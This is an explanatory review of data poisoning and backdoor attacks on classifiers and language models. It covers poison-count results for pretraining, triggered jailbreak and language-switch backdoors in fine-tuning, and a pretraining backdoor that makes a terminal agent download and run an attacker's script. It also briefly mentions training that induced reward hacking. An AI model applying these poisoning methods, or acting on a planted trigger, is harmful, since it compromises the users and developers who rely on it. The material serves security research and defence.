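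A linear approximation shows what transfer depends on. Let $\nabla L$ be the gradient of the target's validation loss with respect to the poison point, and let $\theta$ be the angle between it and the same gradient computed on the surrogate. If the attacker moves the poison a small distance $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla L \rVert \cos\theta.$$

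The length of the target's gradient limits how much any attacker can gain from the step. The cosine is the fraction of this maximum gain that an attacker keeps by using the surrogate, and it equals 1 if the surrogate is the target itself.

Demontis and colleagues related both factors to a model's complexity, which is how closely it can fit its training data. Within one type of learner, regularization controls complexity. For example, an SVM has low complexity at $C = 0.01$, where regularization is strong, and high complexity at $C = 100$. They tested SVMs and other classifiers, each at two levels of complexity, on images of the digits 8 and 9. They used 500 training images, added up to 125 poison images (20% of the poisoned training set), and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

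Poisoning harmed high-complexity targets more than low-complexity targets of the same type, as expected from their longer gradients. The best surrogates mostly had about the same complexity as the target, since their gradients and the target's tended to point in similar directions. However, attacks crafted on low-complexity logistic regression and ridge classifiers, which are both linear, transferred better to linear targets in general. A similar experiment on photographs of faces confirmed the main findings, but the surrogate's complexity made no clear difference, probably because the training sets had only 300 images.

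So an attacker doesn't need the victim's exact data or learner, though it helps to know roughly how strongly the victim regularizes. But random forests, which combine many decision trees, were quite robust to the transferred poison. Neural networks were also robust when the poison came from low-complexity linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these models have enough capacity to fit a few odd points without changing how they classify the rest.

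In some cases, poison computed on a surrogate did more damage than poison computed on the target. The approximation rules this out, because a cosine can't exceed 1, but it describes only one small step, and a search takes many. Even with full knowledge of the target, and therefore the right gradient, a search can stop at a poor local peak, while a smoother surrogate may guide the poison past it to a higher one.

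### Mislabelled data as a baseline

The simplest way to poison a classifier is to mislabel training data. In the 2012 experiment, one optimized image did far more harm than the mislabelled digit it started from. With many poison points, however, random labelling mistakes might do as much damage.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, tested this for an attacker who can change the labels of existing training points but not their features. This is realistic if a system learns from its users' feedback, as some spam filters do. Even for this attacker, finding the best labels to flip is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known, and there are roughly $10^{107}$ ways to choose 100 labels out of 500. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared four approximate searches with simple rules that flip the labels of random points, of the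 points nearest to the boundary, or of those farthest from it.

On most of the five real datasets, the searches did more damage than the simple rules. With 20% of the labels wrong, the searches pushed the error to almost 50%, about the same as guessing between two equally common classes, while the simple rules hardly reached 30%. Random flips are a serious attack if the attacker can make enough of them, but choosing the labels carefully adds perhaps another 20 percentage points of error for the same number of flips.

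Flipping the labels of the points farthest from the boundary worked rather well against linear SVMs, but not against SVMs with an RBF kernel, probably because distant points have little influence there. Choosing these points requires the trained boundary, or a surrogate for it, but no search.

### The Hammer and the Nut

Cinà and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs bilevel optimization, which searches for the points that hurt the classifier most, to damage a linear classifier. Their heuristic instead puts mislabelled points where the class under attack is densest. No linear boundary can separate the two classes there, because the mislabelled points sit among correctly labelled ones.

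To find a dense region, the attacker needs labelled examples from the same distribution as the training data. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the examples of the class under attack. The heuristic estimates the density at a possible poison point $x_p$ as

$$\hat{P}(x_p) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_p - x_i \rVert^2}{h}\right),$$

where $h$ is the average distance between two examples. The sum is large if many examples lie close to $x_p$.

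Searching over every pixel would be slow, so the heuristic picks a few random examples, called prototypes, and builds each poison point as a weighted sum of them. It starts with random weights and adjusts them by gradient ascent until the density stops rising. The attacker then gives the point the label of the other class and repeats the process with new prototypes to make the next point. About 15 prototypes were enough for digits, and 30 for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 features each.

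The heuristic still uses a gradient, but of a density, and it never trains or queries a classifier. The attacker only has to model the data and doesn't need to know the type of learner, the value of $C$ or the victim's training set.

Cinà and colleagues compared the heuristic with random label flips and with the bilevel attacks on SVMs and logistic regression. For MNIST digits, they used 400 training images and added up to 100 poison images. For CIFAR-10, they used 300 training images and up to 75 poison images to separate ships from frogs and ships from horses. In both cases, poison made up at most 20% of the resulting training set. The heuristic did about as much damage as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the classifier was weakly regularized. It also worked on tasks with three digits, whereas the 2012 attack handles only two classes.

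The times below are for producing all the poison at the 20% level. Each range covers two pairs of classes and two values of $C$.

| Classifier and data | Bilevel attack | Density heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, MNIST | 123–168 seconds | about 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 261–460 seconds | about 11 seconds |
| SVM, CIFAR-10 | 40–116 seconds | 6–7 seconds |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 6,386–17,789 seconds | 7–9 seconds |

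The difference in running time was largest for logistic regression on CIFAR-10. In one task, the bilevel attack took almost 17,000 seconds (more than four and a half hours), and the heuristic took 9 seconds. The difference was smaller for SVMs, where an attacker could easily have waited the two or three minutes that the bilevel attack needed.

These results come from linear classifiers, and Cinà and colleagues left non-linear ones to future work. The share of poison was also large. With 400 training images there are about 200 of each digit, so if all 100 poison images imitate the same digit, there is one mislabeled image of that digit for every two correctly labeled ones. With that much poison, it is not surprising that the exact position of each image matters less. Cinà and colleagues show, in an example with two features, that the most damaging place for a poison point is far from the dense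 region where their heuristic tends to put it. An attacker who can add only one point has much more reason to look for that place.

The attacker also needs data similar to the victim's training set, though not the training set itself. Anyone can collect handwritten digits, but an attacker who wants to poison a bank's fraud detector may find it much harder to get labelled transactions that resemble the bank's.

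### What the optimization was for

The early attacks show that an attacker could do serious harm without optimizing through the victim's model. The 2012 attack optimized its poison for a different reason, to measure how much damage an attacker could do with a given number of points. A defender wants to know this regardless of what real attackers do. If an SVM withstands the best possible poison, it also withstands a dictionary attack or random labels, provided the analysis allows such points.

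The assumption of full knowledge serves the same purpose. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues warned against security through obscurity, in which a system is safe only as long as its design stays secret. They recommended that designers simulate attacks before deploying a classifier, and generally assume that the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features. Assuming that a poisoning attacker also has the training data extends this precaution.

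In the later experiments, poison from a surrogate or a density estimate sometimes beat poison optimized with full knowledge, which shows that the search's tendency to stop at local peaks can matter in practice. Demontis and colleagues call white-box results "empirical upper bounds" on the damage, but their own transfer results show that such a bound can be too low. A successful optimized attack proves only that at least that much damage is possible, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the learner is safe.

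Suya and colleagues provide some reassurance for linear classifiers. The four optimized attacks they compared mostly did about equally well on the same data, and the choice of data made a much larger difference. The same amount of poison raised the error by over 30 percentage points on the Enron emails, 7.9 points on photographs of dogs and fish, and only 2.7 points on the digits 6 and 9. The attacks may perform similarly because they all come close to the maximum possible damage or because they share a weakness. The theoretical results on separation and permitted range favour the first explanation for well-separated digits, but they don't give the exact maximum for any of these datasets.

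The vulnerability of the Enron data also helps explain the SpamBayes result. Both experiments used mail derived from Enron, and in both, a small share of poison did great damage. Email lets an attacker submit very extreme points, and a message containing the whole dictionary is about as extreme as possible. An attacker can easily find such a point with a hand-made rule. Pixel values between 0 and 1 leave much less room for extreme points, so an attacker on digits has more to gain from placing points carefully.

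### When the defender adjusts the learner

An estimate of the worst case can also be too high. The 2012 attack kept $C$ at 1, but many developers choose $C$ by testing several values on validation data. Poison that changes the classifier may also change which value looks best.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, built this response into the attacker's problem. They studied models whose training loss includes a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\lambda}\lVert w \rVert^2$, so a higher $\lambda$ means stronger regularization, like a lower $C$ in an SVM. The defender chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the loss on a clean validation set, while the attacker chooses the poison $D_p$ to maximize it:

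$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{D_p}\ L(D_{\text{val}}, w^\star), \qquad w^\star = \arg\min_w \Bigl[ L(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p, w) + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{\lambda}\lVert w \rVert^2 \Bigr].$$

The attacker knows everything here, including the validation set. The computation alternates between moving the attacker's poison up the gradient of the validation loss and moving the learner's $\lambda$ down it.

They tested logistic regression on three two-class tasks: digits, pictures of clothing, and photographs of dogs and fish. Each task had 512 clean training examples and up to 85 poison points. When they fixed $\lambda$ at a very low value or at the best value for clean data, the attack increased the error substantially. With a very high fixed value, poison had little effect, but the model was noticeably less accurate even without an attack. When the defender could relearn $\lambda$, the error rose only moderately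 and then levelled off, and accuracy on clean data didn't suffer. The chosen $\lambda$ rose with the amount of poison, and this increase reduced the influence of the poison points on the weights.

A small neural network with about 266,000 parameters behaved similarly on the photographs. With weak, fixed regularization, its error reached 12% when the attacker added 85 points. With relearned regularization, the error stopped rising once poison reached about 10%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that earlier work, which held such settings fixed, gave an "overly pessimistic" view of how vulnerable these models are.

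Their more optimistic result depends on validation data that the attacker cannot alter. In these experiments, the defender had 171 trusted examples, one for every three clean training examples. A developer who has to tune the model on data from the same untrusted sources can't count on the same protection, because poison in the validation set could make a vulnerable setting look like the best one.

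## How is a language model backdoored by someone with no access to it?

In the first backdoor attacks, on neural networks that classify images, the attacker had much more power than someone who posts a web page.

### From marked images to trigger sentences

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays another company to train a neural network. The customer chooses the network's architecture and checks the finished network on test images that the company hasn't seen. The company controls everything else, so a malicious one can add training data, change the training settings or even set the parameters by hand.

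Gu and colleagues mainly added training data. For a digit classifier, they copied training images, brightened one or a few pixels in a corner that is otherwise always dark, and gave the copies false labels. In one version, they wanted the network to read each marked digit as the next digit up, and it did so for more than 99% of marked test images. On unmarked images, it was as accurate as a network trained without the altered copies. In a second experiment, the trigger was a Post-it-sized sticker on a traffic sign, and the network misread more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed limit signs.

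The attack still relied on control over training. In some of the digit experiments, training didn't converge until Gu and colleagues changed the step size and the number of images per batch, which someone who only contributes data can't do. They also noted that the attack worked even when marked images made up only 10% of the training data, which is a high poison rate by later standards.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied an attacker without this control. The attacker doesn't know the network or the rest of the training data, and can only add a few images with labels the attacker chooses. An insider on the team that collects the images could do this. The researchers tested the attack on a face recognition network trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The attacker wants the network to mistake one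 person for another, for example to get into a building.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One particular photograph, with slight noise | 5 | 100% |
| Medium-sized glasses pasted onto faces | 57 | about 90% |
| Random pattern blended into the whole image | 115 | over 97% |
| Large black-framed glasses, blended faintly into the training images | 57 | 7.25% |
| Any of the glasses tested, blended faintly into the training images | 577 | over 90% |

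The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Here, the payload is the network identifying a face as the person the attacker chose. Five poisoned images were enough to make the network misidentify one photograph. Triggers that work on any face required more. Purple sunglasses needed a tenth as many images as black frames, perhaps because they cover more of the area around the eyes. But even 577 images are less than 0.1% of the dataset, and the network's accuracy on ordinary faces hardly changed.

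Chen and colleagues also tested wrong triggers, such as a different pair of glasses. These never activated the backdoor, so the network had learned to respond to one specific pair rather than to glasses in general.

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, applied the same method to text, attacking a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They inserted a harmless sentence at random places in negative reviews and changed the labels to positive. With 10,000 training reviews and a poison rate of 1%, the network classified about 95% of negative reviews containing the sentence as positive. The attacker needed a small sample of the training data, but no knowledge of the network.

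Some later attacks on language models returned to optimization. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) needed only about 100 poisoned examples, but they optimized them using a crude approximation of the model that ignores word order. This approximation acts as a surrogate, so their attack isn't optimization-free by the definition used here.

### How a document plants a backdoor

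Because pretraining text supplies its own labels, the attacker only has to write the text. Suppose a document begins with ordinary text $a$, continues with a trigger $\tau$, and ends with a payload consisting of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The payload contributes

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid a, \tau, y_{<j})$$

to the training loss. Training tries to lower this sum like any other part of the loss, and that means making the payload more probable after this opening and trigger.

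The last layer of a language model gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $z_v$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

At each position, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_v$ is $p_v - 1$ for the token that actually comes next and $p_v$ for every other token. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its derivative, so it raises the score of the attacker's token and lowers all the others. If the model gives the attacker's token a probability of 0.1%, the derivative for that token is $-0.999$, close to its limit of $-1$. At a probability of 90%, the derivative is only $-0.1$. The first poisoned documents therefore have a strong effect on the score, and the effect weakens as the model learns the payload.

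These changes affect parameters that the model uses for all text, so a single poisoned document could also change what the model writes when there is no trigger. The attacker helps keep the backdoor conditional on the trigger by varying the opening text between documents and repeating only the trigger, so that the trigger is the only feature that always comes before the payload. The clean documents also help, because they train the model to continue text normally when the trigger is absent.

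Gibberish is an especially simple payload. If the attacker draws its tokens at random, the model can't learn which token comes next, so it minimizes its loss by spreading its probability evenly over the vocabulary. After the trigger, the model then produces new gibberish each time, without having memorized any of the attacker's.

An attacker who wants a language model to produce a particular continuation in a particular context can put examples of exactly that into the training data, whereas the 2012 attacker had to search for a damaging point. The developer's training run computes all the gradients involved.

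### The 250-document result

This explains why poisoned documents push a model in the direction the attacker wants, but not how many the attacker needs. Earlier pretraining experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. According to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, Souly and colleagues set out to test this assumption. One earlier experiment used a share of 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

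They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a fixed computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, which gave eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

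The payload was gibberish, and the measure of success was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\Bigr).$$

A perplexity of 200 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 200 tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 excerpts that the models had not trained on, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text had visibly degraded.

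The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. The table shows the results with 250 documents for models trained on the standard amount of text. The perplexity figures are approximate, read from curves published by Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the work.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison's share of tokens | Rise in perplexity near the end of training |
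|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model was the least affected, even though poison made up the largest share of its data. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart, and each model ended with a rise of between about 355 and 460.

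The timing of the backdoor's appearance also fits the number of poisoned documents better than their share of the training data. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor began to appear 20–25% of the way through training, after the models had trained on roughly 100 to 125 of them. With 250, it appeared 45–75% of the way through, after roughly 110 to 190. When Souly and colleagues trained the 600-million-parameter model on half or twice as much text, the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents, although the amount of clean text between them varied fourfold.

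"Near-constant" is a reasonable description of these results, but the experiment tested only three document counts, so it couldn't detect small differences between model sizes. The minimum for each size could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and the largest model might need twice as many as the smallest, or half as many. The results do rule out the possibility that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. The largest model trained on nearly 22 times as much text as the smallest, so it would then have needed somewhere between 2,200 and 5,400 documents.

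### Switching language

Producing gibberish is a breakdown of the model's normal behaviour, and results for it might not hold for a more specific change. Souly and colleagues therefore also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published its training data and many intermediate versions, called checkpoints. This let them resume pretraining partway through and add poison, which took much less compute than starting again. In each poisoned text, a German translation replaced part of the English after the trigger.

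They reported three measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model switches to German.
- Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without a trigger on which it stays in English.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts on which it stays in English when they contain a phrase that resembles the trigger but isn't the same.

Near-trigger accuracy, like the test with the wrong glasses in the face recognition experiment, shows whether a backdoor also responds to lookalikes of its trigger. A backdoor that did would be set off by accident more often, and a defender could find it without guessing the exact trigger.

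Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia's training data from halfway through pretraining, at rates from 0.1% to 5%. They varied the rate by changing both how many batches contained poison and how much poison each of those batches contained. Attack success rates were similar across runs after the same number of poisoned texts, even though the runs with lower poison rates had included much more clean text by then.

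The one exception was that the model needed to train on more poisoned texts in total when poison made up a large part of each poisoned batch. Packing the same texts into fewer batches gives fewer parameter updates towards the payload. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of these updates in sequence, but they leave this for further research.

In another test, Souly and colleagues inserted batches made up entirely of poison at three points in pretraining, after about 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches. They kept the learning rate (the size of each update) the same. At all three points, the attack success rate was high after four poisoned batches, so the clean text the model had already seen made little difference. But a Pythia batch holds 1,024 texts, so four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned texts. The number 250 therefore depends on the payload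 and on how the poison is spread out.

The poisoned batches didn't lower clean accuracy. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, but it recovered quickly when training continued on clean text, so a short period of clean training can help the attacker by making the backdoor more precise. On seven standard tests of language ability, the backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original.

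### Poison in fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues next poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta, to make it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse when they included the trigger. The fine-tuning data contained ordinary instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and harmful answers. There were always as many refusals as harmful answers.

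The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of other data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy, which here measure how often the model still refuses without the trigger, stayed high. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all of them without the trigger and 93% with a similar phrase in its place.

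The same model answered 75% of questions correctly on a school science test, compared with 95% for the original Llama. A model fine-tuned on the same number of unpoisoned examples scored only 50%, so most of the decline probably came from the fine-tuning data in general, which contained no multiple-choice questions.

The results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which Souly and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these runs:

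$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. The dataset size does matter here, but only slightly. If $n$ rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the formula requires about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the data equally well, so it is best to treat this one as a summary of their runs and not as a law.

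The learning rate had a much larger effect. Raising it sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20. A developer's choice of settings can therefore matter more to the attacker than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data.

Later fine-tuning experiments support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not that the same number is enough in every setting. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately in 161 runs with a more complex payload. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether a backdoor took hold, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) also found that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and that adding similar clean data can strengthen a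 backdoor.

### What the attacker knew

The fine-tuning attacks used somewhat more information about the victim than the pretraining attack did.

| Information or access | Gibberish backdoor in pretraining | Backdoors in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | not used | not used |
| Position of the poison in training | random | mostly random |
| Text similar to the training data | openings from public documents | questions and answers in the victim's format |
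| Answers from the victim | not used | used to prepare examples |
| A place in the training data | assumed | assumed |

Because the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, the attacker can prepare the same few hundred for any model in the range tested. The attacker also doesn't need to estimate the size of the developer's dataset, which many developers keep secret. That estimate would be necessary if success depended on the poison's share of the data. The attacker still has to guess the right number of documents, since the attack gives no feedback before the developer has finished training.

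The fine-tuning experiments used some access to the models. Souly and colleagues asked the Llama model their harmful questions and kept only those it refused. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they also had the model write the German answers, so that the German would resemble its normal output. A real attacker could probably guess which questions an assistant refuses, and could get German text elsewhere. But these experiments don't measure how well the attack works without access to the model.

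The attack's most demanding assumption is that the attacker can get the poison into the training data. Developers filter and deduplicate web text, so writing 250 documents doesn't put 250 documents into the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker who posts comments on web pages might have to alter between 100,000 and one million pages to get 250 through. Anthropic considers getting poison into the training data the attacker's main difficulty, and points out that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. But one long page might not work as well as 250 separate documents, because the Pythia results suggest that spreading poison over more updates helps.

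### How far the results extend

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and German as payloads partly because they could measure both during pretraining. They couldn't see the effect of a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers at that stage, because a base model that hasn't learned to refuse will continue harmful text anyway. The payloads in the pretraining experiments were therefore low-stakes. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety training. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models.

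None of the pretrained models went through realistic post-training. A small amount of corrective fine-tuning, a simplified version of post-training, removed most of the language-switching backdoor. Later work such as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) measures what remains of a backdoor after each stage of post-training.

Even ordinary training on clean text weakened the backdoors. Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison to Pythia's training data once the attack success rate was close to 100%, then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches. The success rate declined slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had distributed the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches, so a high success rate right after poisoning is a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last. In the Llama experiments,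 when all the poison came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero. The 72 models trained from scratch were not tested this way, because their poisoned documents were spread throughout training.

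## Do simple triggers survive further training and carry harmful actions?

Making a base model produce gibberish is a limited success for an attacker. Most people use models that have been through post-training, on data that developers select far more carefully than web text, and this training might remove the backdoor. Many language models also now work as agents that run commands on their users' computers, and an attacker would gain more from controlling those commands than from producing gibberish.

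### What clean training does to a backdoor

Clean post-training data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model never trains on a normal response to it. Any change in how the model responds to the trigger is a side effect of other changes to its parameters. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this side effect with a linear approximation. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of the loss on triggered inputs followed by the payload, and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. One clean update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the backdoor's loss by about

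$$-\eta\, g_b \cdot g_c.$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the loss rises and the payload becomes less likely. If they are perpendicular, the backdoor does not change.

Clean training should therefore weaken a backdoor most when it happens to train against the payload. Souly and colleagues did this to their language-switching backdoor by fine-tuning on German questions with English answers. About 2,000 of these examples brought the success rate in Pythia close to zero, and 100 were enough to bring it below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. A developer who doesn't know the payload can't choose examples that counter it so directly.

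Zhan and colleagues measured the effect of less specific training under a different threat, in which the attacker gives the developer a model that already contains a backdoor. The developer then trains it on clean data to be a software-engineering agent. Before this training, the payload appeared on all triggered inputs. Instruction tuning cut the rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Reinforcement learning probably had little effect because the payload doesn't appear in training if the trigger never does, so the reward can't discourage it.

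### Poisoned chatbots

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to track the effects of poisoned pretraining data through to a finished chatbot. They trained five models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant in the chat formats of five existing models, none of which matched the format of the final chatbot. They then instruction-tuned and preference-tuned the models on clean data.

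| Attack | Intended effect | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish | yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | yes | Leaked more than a hand-written attack on unpoisoned models, except at the smallest size |
| Jailbreak | Answering harmful requests | yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
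| Belief manipulation | Preferring one product, or a false fact, over another | no | Clear bias towards the attacker's choice |

Post-training opposes the jailbreak attack most directly, because the safety data consisted of good responses to harmful requests. But Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models, which trained on only 5% of the usual data, may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the poisoned model often produced incoherent text, unlike the unpoisoned model. The poison evidently still had some effect, so this experiment is weak evidence that safety training would remove a jailbreak backdoor from a more capable model.

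Zhang and colleagues then lowered the poison rate for the gibberish attack, and the attack still clearly persisted at 0.001%. That rate amounts to a million tokens, about 2.4 times as many as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. So a gibberish backdoor of roughly that size can survive post-training, at least when the poison looks like a conversation.

### An agent that runs the attacker's command

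The payload in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* was a terminal command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so one memorized command gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

The researchers assumed that the attacker could add documents making up at most 0.1% of the pretraining corpus's tokens, but could not choose their positions. The attacker knew nothing about the model's architecture, its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the clean data or the training settings. The attacker also didn't know the system prompt, the tools or the chat template (the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's).

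They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Qwen3, an open model family. Each model received 100 billion tokens. The researchers then turned each one into a command-line agent with clean data:

- Instruction tuning used about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them on terminal use.
- Preference tuning used about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe responses.
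- Reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks with automatically checkable results.

The study compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths appear on that company's machines without any action by the attacker.

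For each trigger, the researchers wrote about 1,000 test prompts and ran the agent on each prompt 32 times. The table shows results for the more effective of two poison designs after the last stage of training, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Trigger | Payload at least once in 32 tries | Payload in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | ordinary string | 13.1% | 0.7% |
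| 1.7 billion | ordinary string | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | ordinary string | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The averages hide large differences between runs. With the ordinary string, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24% to 84% over 32 tries, although they differed only in their random seed.

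Counting a prompt as a success after one hit in 32 tries makes the attack look much stronger than a single try would. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^{32},$$

which is already 48% when $p$ is 2%. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to break into any machine at a large company. For one user making one request, the single-try rate is the relevant one.

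The two rates also show that the rare string's successes were concentrated on a small share of prompts. If all prompts had the same 1.8% chance per try, about 44% of them would have produced the payload within 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts, the agent produced it in about one in six tries. An attacker with the rare string would therefore gain more from reaching many different tasks than from repeating the same one.

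Unlike in the models that Zhan and colleagues studied, this backdoor activated more often after instruction tuning. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, the average rate over 32 tries rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after instruction tuning. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning hardly changed it. The base model had not yet learned the agent's chat format and could hardly do terminal tasks, so the test couldn't detect much at that stage, and the low starting rate doesn't show that the backdoor was weak.

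### How specific the backdoor is

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the poison. At every model size, poisoned and unpoisoned models had average scores on standard benchmarks within one percentage point of each other. After post-training, the poisoned models produced the payload in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger, and unpoisoned models never produced it.

The ordinary-string backdoor also worked on file paths that weren't in the poisoned documents. After instruction tuning, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the payload within 32 tries on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from those documents. In the earlier face recognition experiment, by contrast, a different pair of glasses never triggered the backdoor. The language models had learned a pattern broader than any single string, which helps an attacker who can't predict the exact paths on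 a victim's machine.

It is less clear how broad the pattern is. The tests with the ordinary string were requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a script is fairly natural. The tests with the rare string were unrelated tasks such as listing files, and the researchers had removed any request to download or install something. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers. The tests without a trigger also used ordinary terminal tasks. None was a setup request with another company's name in the path, so they don't show whether such a request would activate the backdoor.

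### Imitated conversations and stated rules

The researchers tried two designs for the poisoned documents. In the demonstration design, which follows Zhang and colleagues, each document imitates a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. In the declaration design, each document is ordinary technical prose stating that the trigger calls for the payload. Neither design uses the finished agent's chat template.

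| Trigger, at 4 billion parameters | Demonstrations, 32 tries | Declarations, 32 tries | Demonstrations, single try | Declarations, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 3.2% | 92.7% | 0.1% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The researchers' explanation is that demonstrations teach the agent a way of responding, which clean conversations can overwrite, while declarations teach it a belief. Clean post-training teaches the agent to use its tools but doesn't correct the belief, so the agent can act on it in a format that never appeared in the poisoned data.

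Other work makes this plausible. In preliminary experiments at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents discussing the tendency of Claude models to exploit flaws in how a task is scored (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Training on these documents could make the behaviour more or less common, even though they didn't demonstrate it. However, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) found that training on synthetic documents often, but not always, implants a genuine belief.

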